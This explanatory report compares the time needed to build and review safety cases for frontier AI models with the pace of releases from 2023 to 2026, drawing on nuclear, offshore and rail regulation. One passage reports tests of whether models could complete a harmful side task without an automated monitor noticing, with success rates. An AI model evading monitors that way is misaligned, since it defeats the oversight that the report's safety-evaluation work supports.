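# Time to Build and Review Safety Cases Compared with the Pace of Frontier AI Releases

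## What a safety case is and which periods matter

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Offshore oil, rail, aviation and defence adopted them later. Since about 2024, researchers and AI developers have been working out how to write them for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

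A regulator may spend years assessing one reactor design. In 2026 the leading AI developers put out new models every few weeks. If each model needs its own safety case, there may not be enough time for one group to write it and another to check it.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the spread of safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly shown that they followed design rules, and critics came to think that this gave them little reason to assess their own systems thoroughly. In a safety case, the company has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. The company gains freedom in how it reaches that level of risk, but the reviewer has to judge each case individually instead of working through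 a checklist. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little hard evidence that the method works, though most practitioners consider it effective.

### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example in which a developer argues that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim is too vague to test, so the developer breaks it into narrower ones. One is that a technically minded person without security expertise, even with the model's help, cannot find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Nobody can test this on a live power grid, so the developer instead gives the model capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system, and claims that the model scores no higher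 than an apprentice does.

The scores are the evidence, but they prove little by themselves. The argument must include reasons to think that the exercises resemble real attacks, that the pass mark is set at the right level, and that the testers got the model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues also list ways the argument could fail, which they call defeaters. One is that a developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks its model happens to be bad at.

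Scoring is automatic and fast, but defending the scores takes longer. To set the pass mark properly, the developer recruits people at different skill levels and has them attempt the same exercises using only internet search. To show that the test drew out the model's full ability, testers repeatedly try new prompts, add tools and train the model further on similar tasks until the gains tail off. An independent reviewer then checks the records. The developer may be able to reuse the human baseline for the next model, but testers have to repeat the rounds of prompting and training.

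An argument from inability also works only until a model gains the capability in question. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its first model with critical cybersecurity capability according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). For a model like that, the developer has to argue that safeguards prevent misuse, which requires different evidence. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no well-established methods existed for such arguments. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. Build times for partial cases therefore probably underestimate the time a complete one would need.

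### Who writes, reviews and decides

The developer has the model, the data and most of the expertise, so it writes the case. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it. A decision-maker, such as the board or a regulator, then uses the case and the review to decide whether to deploy or license the system, or in some settings whether to build it at all. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. Either the reviewer or the decision-maker can send the case back to the developer, and each return adds another round of writing and review.

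Good reviewers are hard to find. Buhl and colleagues say a reviewer needs expertise in both frontier AI and risk assessment, the capacity to go through a case in depth, powers to gather information, and access to the model. An internal safety team knows the model well but is less independent, while an ethics board is more independent but has less time and hands-on knowledge. A regulator may have to pay above its usual salaries to attract people from industry. Buhl and colleagues conclude from older industries that safety cases suffer badly from errors and confirmation bias without a capable reviewer. They suggest that new review bodies start by giving advice and gain the power to decide once they have had practice.

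They also thought review should be more prompt and thorough for frontier AI than in a crowded industry, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. But a reviewer's workload also depends on the number of models, which has grown a great deal since 2024.

### Four periods

Build time is the time a developer needs to gather evidence and write the safety case. Review time is the time someone who did not write it needs to examine it and reach a decision. The testing window is the period before a model's release when testers have access to it. This window has shrunk at some developers. The release interval is the time between one release and the next from the same developer.

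The first three periods can overlap. Test results become evidence, so the testing window usually falls inside build time. An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests the model or reviews the developer's safety claims. If an external evaluator uses the same window to check the developer's findings, the window is also part of the review.

Build time can also begin long before the model is finished. Buhl and colleagues advise developers to sketch the case while they plan a training run. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI researchers for treating the safety case as a justification produced at deployment, when the developer can say little more than that it found no problems. In the older industries, work on the case starts with the design and continues until the product is retired. Only tests of the finished model cannot start early, so a developer that followed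 this practice might spend a year building a case and hold up the release only for the last few weeks of it.

### Release dates from 2023 to 2026

The table dates each model from when people outside the developer first had access to it, including as a preview. It counts models that a developer released on the same day as one release, excludes the smallest models (GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku), and counts each Google version number once. Each interval belongs to the year in which it ends.

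| Year | Developer | Main releases | Median interval (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 (Mar 14), GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 6) | 237 |
| 2023 | Anthropic | Claude (Mar 14), Claude 2 (Jul 11), Claude 2.1 (Nov 21) | 126 |
| 2023 | Google | PaLM 2 (May 10), Gemini 1.0 (Dec 6) | 210 |
| 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o (May 13), o1-preview (Sep 12) | 156 |
| 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 (Mar 4), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 20), upgraded 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 22) | 108 |
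| 2024 | Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Feb 15), Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec 11) | 186 |
| 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (Feb 27), GPT-4.1 (Apr 14), o3 (Apr 16), GPT-5 (Aug 7), GPT-5.1 (Nov 12), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | 72 |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 24), Claude 4 (May 22), Opus 4.1 (Aug 5), Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 29), Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) | 75 |
| 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 25), Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 18) | 171 |
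| 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex (Feb 5), GPT-5.4 (Mar 5), GPT-5.5 (Apr 23), GPT-5.6 (Jun 26), GPT-6 Astra (Sep 3) | 56 |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Opus 4.6 (Feb 5), Sonnet 4.6 (Feb 17), Mythos Preview (Apr 7), Opus 4.7 (Apr 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Jun 9), Sonnet 5 (Jun 30), Opus 5 (Jul 24), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Sep 1), Opus 5.5 (Sep 22), Sonnet 5.5 (Sep 28), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Nov 9) | 23 |
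| 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 19) | 93 (one interval) |

Most of the recent Anthropic dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), and AI News Today lists OpenAI's for 2023 and 2024. LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* dates GPT-6 Astra to September 3. The rows for 2026 stop in February for Google and in September for OpenAI, so neither covers the whole year. OpenAI's median for 2026 is 56 days whether GPT-5.6 is dated from its limited preview or from general access. Tosea's *GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra & Luna* puts the preview on June 26, and Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) reports general access from July 9.

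Anthropic's typical interval between releases fell from about four months in 2023 to about three weeks in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from nearly eight months to eight weeks. Even so, Constellation Research wrote in September that OpenAI had fallen behind the pace of its rivals. Google's figures cover too few releases to show a clear trend.

Some releases also come close together. OpenAI and Anthropic both released a model on February 5, 2026, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 six days apart. A government body that reviewed both companies' releases would have received 14 between January 1 and September 3, an average of one every two and a half weeks.

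### The arithmetic of waiting

The build time is B weeks, the review time is R weeks, and the release interval is T weeks. If every release waits for its safety case, and work on the case begins when the model is finished, each release comes B + R weeks later than it otherwise would. With enough people to handle several cases at once, a developer could still release a model every T weeks, but each model would be older when it came out. With B = 4, R = 6 and T = 4, two newer models would already be finished and waiting when each model came out.

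A single review team is a tighter limit. Over nT weeks the developer submits n cases. If R is greater than T, the team falls behind and completes only nT/R of them. The backlog is the difference:

n − nT/R = n(1 − T/R)

If R = 6 weeks, T = 4 weeks and n = 12, the team has completed eight reviews after 48 weeks, and four releases are still waiting. The first case gets its decision six weeks after submission, and each later case takes two weeks (R − T) longer than the one before it, so the twelfth gets its decision after 28 weeks. The six-week review time is only an illustration, but the four-week release interval is realistic. Anthropic's releases in 2026 came 29 days apart on average, and for a queue the average matters more than the median.

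A second team would stop the backlog from forming. Two teams together finish a review every three weeks on average, which is faster than cases arrive. But each review still takes six weeks, so the extra staff would not help a developer that wants to release a model one month after finishing it.

Reusing parts of an earlier safety case shortens both building and review. If a share s of the earlier case still holds, build time B falls to roughly (1 − s)B, and review time R falls to (1 − s)R plus the time needed to check that the reused part still applies. If half the case carries over and that check takes half a week, a six-week review shrinks to three and a half weeks, so one team can keep up with a release every four weeks.

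A developer can plan to reuse a safety case by defining its scope to allow for some change. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, plus a limited amount of further training. Once changes exceed that allowance, the developer has to prepare a new case. A change that large is material, meaning that it requires revision and another review. The threshold for a material change therefore determines how many of the releases in the table would need full revision and review.

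Anthropic already carries conclusions over from one model to the next. Anthropic (2026) found that Opus 5.5 did not reach the company's higher risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomous research. Sonnet 5.5 was less capable on most tests, so the company applied the same conclusion to it. Haiku 5.5 followed on October 7. Because it was not at the frontier, Anthropic ran only automated tests on chemical and biological weapons and left out those with human experts and participants.

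This saves time and is reasonable where the newer model really is weaker. But a model that ranks lower overall can still be better at particular skills. Haiku 5.5 did better than the larger Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to use the predictions to design new ones. Anthropic also acknowledges that a weaker model can behave in ways its developer did not intend, so it ran new tests of whether Haiku 5.5 could carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor catching it. When the monitor could not read the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one test, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5, partly because Haiku 5.5 often declined to try.

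## Nuclear reactors: design assessments that take years

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) usually takes four to five years to assess a new reactor design. It does this through the Generic Design Assessment (GDA), which began in 2007 as a way to settle most safety questions at the design stage. The assessment is generic because ONR judges the design without reference to a particular site. No law requires a GDA, but ONR expects most companies that want to build a nuclear power station to request one.

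### From submission to acceptance

ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) divides the work into three steps. In Step 1, which takes about 12 months, ONR and the designer agree what the assessment will cover, and the designer looks for gaps between its documents and what ONR expects. Step 2 takes another 12 months, during which inspectors check the main safety claims for any flaw that would rule the reactor out. In Step 3, which takes about 24 months, they examine the evidence behind those claims. If the designer is not ready for the next step, ONR can postpone it and may move its specialists to other work, which can add to the delay.

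The designer's main submission is a generic safety case covering the reactor from construction to decommissioning. It must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. In British law, that means taking every safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. For a full assessment, ONR typically looks at 22 topics, including the fuel and core, structural integrity, human factors and fire safety. A separate report covers theft and sabotage.

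ONR's inspectors review the top-level claims broadly and then check a sample of the evidence in depth, mostly in areas where a weakness would be most serious. They sometimes run their own calculations or hire contractors to do so. Sampling saves a great deal of time, but it works only if the documents let an inspector trace any claim to its evidence.

Inspectors put their questions to the designer in three grades:

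- A regulatory query asks for clarification or more information and does not imply that anything is wrong.
- A regulatory observation identifies a possible shortfall that the designer must do new work to resolve.
- A regulatory issue identifies a shortfall serious enough to prevent acceptance.

The designer answers each observation or issue with a plan that sets out the work and how long it should take. The work may change the design, the safety case or both, and the designer then has to update its other documents to match. If the designer answers a query badly, ONR can turn the query into an observation or an issue.

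A successful assessment ends with a Design Acceptance Confirmation, which means ONR is confident that a company could build and run the reactor safely on a site with the characteristics the designer assumed. If significant problems remain but look solvable, ONR can issue an interim confirmation, but safety-related construction cannot start until those problems are solved. ONR can also decline to accept the design.

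### How long the assessments took

ONR began assessing four designs in 2007, and the companies behind two of them withdrew. The table shows the two assessments that finished and the three large ones that followed.

| Design | Start | Finish | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR (EDF and Areva) | 2007 | 2012 | 5 years |
| AP1000 (Westinghouse) | 2007 | 2017 | 10 years, with a pause of several years |
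| UK ABWR (Hitachi-GE) | 2013 | 2017 | 4 years |
| UK HPR1000 (CGN, EDF and GNI) | 2017 | 2022 | 5 years |
| Rolls-Royce SMR | April 2022 | No completion announced by early December 2026 | 57 months planned |

The Rolls-Royce SMR is a small modular reactor, which the company intends to build largely in a factory. The company applied to enter the GDA in December 2021, according to the Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Rolls-Royce SMR*. ONR started Step 1 in April 2022 and spent 12 months on it (ONR, 2023). In its summary of Step 2, ONR expected the whole assessment to take 57 months, including 29 for Step 3, and to end in December 2026. That leaves 16 months for Step 2, four more than the indicative length. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, gave an earlier expected finish of August 2026, but that month passed without an announcement. Almost every AI model in the release table came out while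 ONR was assessing this reactor.

### What used the time

In July 2024, 27 months into the assessment, an inspector reported in ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR* finding no fundamental safety shortfall that could stop ONR from permitting construction. This overall judgement depended on supporting evidence that the company still had to supply and ONR still had to assess. No regulator had examined the design before, so ONR had no earlier review to draw on.

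Much of Step 3 is therefore spent producing evidence as well as reading it. This is partly deliberate, because ONR wants to see designs early, when changes are cheap, and accepts that some evidence cannot exist until a manufacturer has worked out the details of a component or tested it. The 57 months include the company's work on the design and evidence as well as ONR's review, so they overstate how long ONR would need to review a finished safety case. It is hard to tell by how much, because the steps do not separate the company's work from the regulator's.

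ONR says the largest risk to completing an assessment is that the designer fails to deliver good documents on time. The regulator can also cause delays if it is short of specialists or unfamiliar with the type of reactor.

The costs also suggest that the designer does more of the work than the regulator. ONR charges the designer for all its own spending from the start of Step 1, including contractors and research. Its guidance gives no standard fee, but ONR warns designers that their own costs will be significantly higher than its charges. If the same held for frontier AI, hiring more reviewers would not help with most of the work, because developers would be doing it.

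### Design changes and the site licence

During the assessment, the designer freezes the design at an agreed date, and the safety case has to match the frozen version exactly. The designer can still propose changes. It sorts them by their possible effect on safety, has a committee oversee the sorting and alerts ONR to the more significant ones. ONR must agree to any significant late change before it becomes part of the assessment. Each step also has a cut-off date for new documents. Under these rules, an AI developer could make only minor or agreed changes to its model once the review began.

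An acceptance lasts ten years. If the design changes in that time, ONR may reassess the affected parts and any knock-on effects, but it does not repeat the rest of the assessment. To renew the acceptance, the designer has to review the whole case, though ONR expects this to take less work than the original assessment. After a long pause, the parties have more to revisit because designs and technical standards will have changed.

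This arrangement suits a product that changes slowly. A company can build the same reactor on several sites and run each one for decades, which makes four or five years of assessment easier to justify. Frontier developers could copy the rule of reassessing only what has changed, but a ten-year acceptance would be of little use for a model that its developer replaces within months.

ONR's confirmation that a design is acceptable has no legal force. A company must obtain a nuclear site licence before installing a reactor, and then needs ONR's permission before safety-related construction begins. These stages cover what a generic assessment cannot settle, such as the local population, earthquake risk, the finished equipment and the competence of the operator. The operator is legally responsible for safety, so it must understand the safety case and cannot simply take it over from the designer.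 ONR will not normally reassess at the site stage what it has already accepted in the design. AI has a similar distinction between a model and a particular product that uses it.

### The American 18-month limit

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months (Executive Order 14300). The NRC has since issued construction permits for three advanced reactor projects, all in 2026.

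| Project | Application | Construction permit | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer, Wyoming (TerraPower's Natrium) | March 2024 | March 2026 | 24 |
| Clinch River, Tennessee (BWRX-300) | May 2025 | September 2026 | 16 |
| Long Mott, Texas (X-energy's Xe-100) | March 2025 | November 2026 | 20 |

The NRC reports shorter times because it starts counting when it formally accepts an application for review. By that count, the Clinch River review took 14 months, according to the NRC (2026). S&P Global had reported a 17-month schedule. Anthropic released at least 12 models or sets of models in those 14 months. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the agency had met its 18-month schedule for Long Mott, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

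Kemmerer's application predates the order. The NRC first planned a 27-month review, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor*, and finished its safety evaluation about eight months early, in December 2025. It had meanwhile set a tighter target of issuing the permit by the end of 2025, which it missed by three months, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*.

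These reviews are much faster than originally planned. Utility Dive had reported that the Clinch River review could run into 2028 on the NRC's generic schedule. *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* (Simon August, 2026) quotes an NRC spokeswoman who credits the early finish of the Long Mott safety review to a core team of technical experts and close work with the applicant. X-energy's chief executive also credited reforms that Congress had mandated over the previous six years, so the order probably does not explain all of the improvement.

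Some of the work also took place before the formal reviews began. TerraPower said it had spent thousands of hours working with NRC staff over more than four years before receiving its permit, according to Construction Owners' *NRC approves Natrium reactor permit*. The owner of Clinch River already held an early site permit. AI developers could similarly discuss their planned tests with reviewers before a model is finished, which would shorten the wait before release but not reduce the total work.

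A company with a construction permit still needs an operating licence to run the reactor. Before the recent permits, Utility Dive reported that reviewing an operating licence application could take up to 36 months. The three projects have not yet shown whether the NRC can decide on such an application within 18 months. Getting a permit quickly also does not guarantee that the reactor will be built on time. TerraPower now aims to finish Kemmerer in 2030, three years later than first planned, and Dow, the chemical company behind Long Mott, has not decided whether to build.

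The NRC is also rewriting its rules. In July 2026 it proposed 553 pages of changes to reactor licensing, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes as possibly the agency's most consequential overhaul in a generation. A narrower rule, which Newsroom America reported as final in October, lets applicants use analyses and test data from government demonstration reactors. This evidence helps only if the commercial reactor is similar enough to the one the government tested.

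### Comparing British and American times

ONR and the NRC have both reviewed the BWRX-300. The British assessment began on January 25, 2024 (Environment Agency, *GDA Step 2 of the GE Vernova Hitachi SMR*) and completed Step 2 in December 2025 (Dalton, 2025, *BWRX-300 Small Modular Reactor Passes Step 2 Of UK's Generic Design Assessment*). ONR spent almost two years on the design without reaching Step 3, the detailed assessment, while the NRC took 14 months to approve construction of a BWRX-300 at Clinch River.

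US licensing is not a safety case regime in the British sense, though, because an American applicant mainly has to show that its reactor meets the NRC's detailed regulations. British law sets a goal, and the designer has to argue that its design reduces risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Partly because of this difference, ONR warns designers that documents written for a foreign regulator are unlikely to be enough on their own.

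The difference is one of degree, since British inspectors also use published standards and American applicants increasingly rely on risk analysis. According to the Breakthrough Institute, Kemmerer was the first power reactor application based fully on risk estimates and performance targets. Even so, the American figures mostly show how fast an experienced regulator can work when it has detailed rules to check against. Frontier AI has few such rules, so the British times are the better guide to how long it takes to assess an open-ended argument, although they include a lot of design work.

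### Britain's attempt to speed up

The British government set up a taskforce in 2025 under the economist John Fingleton to review nuclear regulation. In his covering letter to the Prime Minister in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) described the task as proposing radical reforms to improve delivery without compromising safety. The taskforce made 47 recommendations, and in March 2026 the government promised to carry out all of them by the end of 2027. The government also wants to cut reactor design assessments to two years, according to *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026). That would be half the 48 months in ONR's guidance.

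The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) says current safety cases are too detailed and serve mainly to satisfy regulators. The government wants shorter, practical documents that operators write and understand themselves, instead of ones that consultants produce "to tick boxes for regulators". It also plans a commission to settle disagreements between regulators, better pay for specialists and wider use of digital tools, including AI for safety analysis.

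One of its examples is the target in ONR's guidance of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the radiation dose that members of the public receive from nuclear sites. The average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, 130 times as much. The government argues that such a low target leads regulators to demand expensive upgrades with no health benefit.

World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ONR has published new safety case guidance and is making its design assessments more flexible. Progress elsewhere has been slower. Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. The Environment Agency has warned that finding enough nuclear experts to carry out the reforms alongside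 its existing work will be critical. Regulators may have to slow some current assessments to redesign the process.

Critics of faster licensing fear that regulators will meet their deadlines by accepting less evidence. A regulator's deadline does not make the designer's evidence arrive sooner. If the evidence is late, the regulator has to refuse the application, miss the deadline or leave the gap for a later stage. By that stage the company may have started building, and mistakes will cost far more to correct, which is what generic assessment was meant to prevent.

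Regulators may also become less independent if they have a duty to promote the industry they regulate, because they may find it harder to turn down its applications. The British government intends to give ONR a legal objective to further growth, climate and national security goals. The American order directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

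Supporters answer that much of the present delay does not improve safety. In the foreword to the government's plan, Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, wrote that the reforms were "not deregulation" and would focus on real risk. He also argued that delay does harm by keeping Britain dependent on fossil fuels. Mike Finnerty, who heads ONR, told S&P Global that the regulator had refined its design assessments over nearly 20 years, and he described the changes to safety cases as removing unnecessary complexity and duplication. A shorter safety case could even improve safety if the people running the plant read it.

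The American permits show that a regulator can decide much faster than it used to. It is too early to tell whether the regulator missed anything, because none of the three plants has been built. On TerraPower's current timetable, the first evidence from an operating reactor will come in 2030 at the earliest.

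## Offshore platforms and trains: review deadlines set by law

The laws on offshore platforms and trains set periods in days or months, whereas British reactor assessments have no legal deadline. Some of these periods require the company to submit its safety case a fixed time before it wants to start work, and others require the regulator to answer by a certain date. A deadline for the regulator lets the company plan, but it may force a decision while questions are still open.

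The offshore rules go back to July 6, 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator be required to submit a safety case to the regulator. Britain wrote this into law in 1992, and Australia later adopted the same approach.

### British platforms: six months' notice

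*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require the operator of a production platform to send its safety case to the regulator at least six months before starting operation. The owner of a non-production installation, such as a mobile drilling rig, must send one at least three months before moving the installation into position. The regulator, which for oil and gas is the Health and Safety Executive acting jointly with the Secretary of State, can agree to a shorter period.

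The six months are a minimum for the operator. The rules set no date by which the regulator must decide, and the platform cannot start until the regulator has accepted the case, so an operator that submits a poor case may wait much longer. To reduce that risk, the operator of a new platform must first send the regulator a design notification, early enough to act on any comments it makes in the following three months.

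For work on a well, the well operator gives the regulator 21 days' notice, or ten for some jobs that involve no drilling, and may begin unless the regulator objects. Well work can therefore go ahead if the regulator is slow to respond, whereas a new platform has to wait. Any fixed review period, including the 30-day window for AI models in the US order of June 2026, needs a rule for what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline.

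An operator that wants to make a material change to an accepted case must send the revised version at least three months in advance and wait for acceptance. The minimum is six weeks if the change concerns a combined operation, in which installations work together. Under the regulations, moving a production platform to a new site is a material change, but work on a well is not. For most other changes, the operator makes the first judgement about whether they are material.

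The old safety case stays in force during the review, so a slow decision delays the change but doesn't shut down the platform. Similarly, an AI developer could keep offering its current model while a reviewer examined the next one. It would lose less than a company with an idle platform, though it might still fall behind competitors.

The operator must also review the whole case thoroughly at least every five years and send the regulator a summary within 28 days of finishing. The regulator can order revisions at any time. If it does not accept the revisions it ordered, it can suspend the case, and the installation then has to stop operating.

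### Australian platforms: 90 days and 30 days

Australian law sets deadlines for the offshore regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA). The *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* (2024) give it 90 days to respond to a new safety case and 30 days to respond to a revised one. NOPSEMA can accept the case, reject it, attach conditions or accept it for only some stages of the facility's life, such as construction.

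NOPSEMA can also reply that it cannot decide in time and propose a new timetable. A late decision is still valid, and the operator cannot treat silence as acceptance. NOPSEMA must therefore reply by day 90, but its reply may simply propose a later date for the decision.

A good deal of work happens before the 90 days begin. NOPSEMA and the operator of a new facility normally have to agree first on the scope of the validation, a written statement by an independent expert on whether the design, construction and installation will protect the people on board. The expert can finish the validation during the review, but NOPSEMA's *Safety cases and validation* says the regulator must receive it before the assessment period ends in order to accept the case. NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Lifecycle Management* advises operators to submit well ahead of the planned work.

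The operator also has to finish its own studies. Vermilion Energy's *Safety Case Revision in Australia* lists the studies that support the safety case for its Wandoo facilities, including analyses of flammable hazards, explosions, and escape and evacuation. NOPSEMA normally examines three or more topics in detail for new cases and five-yearly revisions. Like ONR, it relies on sampling, which helps explain how it can review a whole facility in three months.

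An operator must submit a revised case as soon as practicable in several situations:

- It plans a modification that the current case does not adequately cover.
- The technical knowledge behind the case has become so outdated that the case no longer meets the requirements.
- It has lost or will remove a control that the case identifies as critical to safety.
- A series of planned modifications would together significantly change the risk of a major accident.

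The rule on a series of modifications matters most for a product that changes often. Without it, an operator could make many small changes that each seemed too minor to review. A frontier developer that updated a model every few weeks could do the same without a similar rule.

The operator must submit a revised case every five years, even if it revised the case recently. This is stricter than the British rule, which requires only a summary of the operator's own review. Between revisions, NOPSEMA can consent to work that departs from the accepted case, provided the work creates no significant new risk and does not significantly increase an existing one.

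### A new facility and a later modification, in days

Suppose an operator submits a safety case for a new facility and, some years later, a revised case for a modification. In both reviews, NOPSEMA asks for more information, gives the operator the shortest reply period in the regulations, and takes the full time allowed for its own review.

| Event | New facility | Modification |
|---|---|---|
| Operator submits the case | Day 0 | Day 0 |
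| NOPSEMA asks for more information | Day 20 | Day 5 |
| Operator replies | Day 50 | Day 15 |
| NOPSEMA decides | Day 90 | Day 30 |

The revision saves 60 days, or two-thirds of the review time, and leaves NOPSEMA 15 days instead of 40 to consider the reply.

Before rejecting a safety case, NOPSEMA must give the operator a reasonable chance to change and resubmit it. Each resubmission starts a new review period of 90 days for a new case or 30 days for a revision. If the operator needs 20 days to make the changes, a new case takes 90 + 20 + 90 = 200 days and a revision takes 30 + 20 + 30 = 80 days. The revision therefore saves 120 days, twice the saving without a resubmission. With k resubmissions, and the same correction time for both, the revision saves 60(k + 1) days.

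The operator may also spend less time writing, because NOPSEMA can allow it to submit only the part of the case that has changed. The British notice periods fall by a smaller proportion, from six months for a new production platform to three months for a material change.

At Anthropic's average pace in 2026, a 90-day review would leave about three of its models under review at any time. With a 30-day review, a single team would almost keep up. A regulator that copied the Australian rules would have to decide whether a new frontier model is more like a modified facility (30 days) or a new one (90 days). That choice would affect the waiting time more than cutting a week or two from either deadline.

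### Trains and the companies that run them

The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) authorises trains that will run in more than one EU country. For a train that stays in one country, the applicant can choose between ERA and the national authority. *Processing the application*, a chapter of the EU's 2018 regulation on vehicle authorisation, allows one month to check that an application is complete. The authority must then decide within four months of confirming that it is complete. If the train matches a type that is already authorised, the authority must decide within one month of receiving the application. ERA's guidance for applicants, *Vehicle Authorisation*, describes these periods as maximums, not targets.

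A company needs a safety certificate from the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) to run trains in Britain. The certificate covers the company's safety management system and lasts up to five years. *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* (2006) give ORR four months to decide on an application. A company that plans a substantial change to its operation has to apply for an amended certificate, and ORR again has four months to decide.

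EU law leaves some changes to an authorised train to the company managing the change, which updates the technical file. More serious changes need a new authorisation. UNIFE (2026), which represents train manufacturers, complains that authorities too readily classify changes to older trains as more serious when documents are missing, which it says can keep fleets out of service for long periods. The authorities have reason to be cautious, because it is hard to judge how much a train has changed without a full record of its earlier state. An AI developer that wanted a shorter review for an updated model would need to keep good records of the version the reviewer had accepted.

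Companies can also save work by having an assessor check a shared change once. CER's *Simplification of the European Vehicle Authorisation Process* (2026), a position paper from an association of railway companies, describes a radio upgrade in France that affected thousands of vehicles of 132 types. Grouping the types into 12 configurations cut technical assessments from 132 to 12. The companies still had to file 132 applications, because ERA's online system could not handle several types at once. Frontier developers might be able to reuse an assessment in this way if several models had the same safeguard and it worked equally well on each.

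### What stops the clock

A deadline means little without a rule for what happens when the regulator needs more information.

| Regime | New case or application | Change | Effect of a request for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore | Six months' notice (production) or three (other) | Three months' notice, or six weeks for combined operations | No decision deadline to stop |
| Australian offshore | 90 days | 30 days | The period keeps running |
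| EU trains | One month to check the file, then four to decide | The same if the change needs a new authorisation | The period keeps running unless the authority has a justified doubt and the applicant agrees to extend it |
| British rail certificates | Four months | Four months | The period starts only when the last requested information arrives |

Suppose a regulator asks a question two months into a review and gets the answer a month later. ORR then has four months from the answer, so its decision is due seven months after the application. In the EU, the decision is still due four months after the authority confirmed that the file was complete, or five if the applicant agrees to pause the deadline for that month. In Australia, the answer to a question about a new safety case arrives at about day 90, when the decision is due. NOPSEMA must then decide almost immediately or propose a new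 timetable.

The British rail rule protects the reviewer's time and gives the applicant a strong reason to send a complete file, but it also lets the regulator push back its own deadline by asking another question. The Australian rule encourages the regulator to ask early, because if it asks late, it has to rush, extend the review or send the case back.

Under the EU rule, the applicant can refuse an extension, and the authority must then decide on the information it has. The authority can deny the authorisation, but an AI developer in a hurry might take that risk if it expected the reviewer to be reluctant to block a release.

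If an EU application is incomplete, the four-month review period starts when the missing information arrives, and the authority must reject an application that is fundamentally deficient. These rules keep the regulator from spending review time waiting for basic documents. But UNIFE says authorities still ask late for documents they did not identify as missing during the initial check, which slows projects that involve several countries.

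### Performance against the deadlines

ERA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2021* (2022) states that the agency made 100% of its decisions on safety certificates, vehicle authorisations and trackside approvals within the legal deadlines in 2021. ERA met these deadlines while issuing about 37% more vehicle authorisations than in 2020. However, agreed extensions are part of the legal timetable, so an applicant could wait longer than five months without ERA missing a deadline.

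Most of ERA's cases are also simple. The European Commission's *progress made towards achieving interoperability of the Union rail system* (2025) counts 7,627 applications to ERA for vehicle authorisation between June 2019 and June 2024, of which 6,942 (91%) were for vehicles that matched an authorised type. According to CER, these cases now take three working days on average, down from five, against a limit of one month. Railway companies still cannot rely on the average when they plan, because ERA is entitled to use the whole month.

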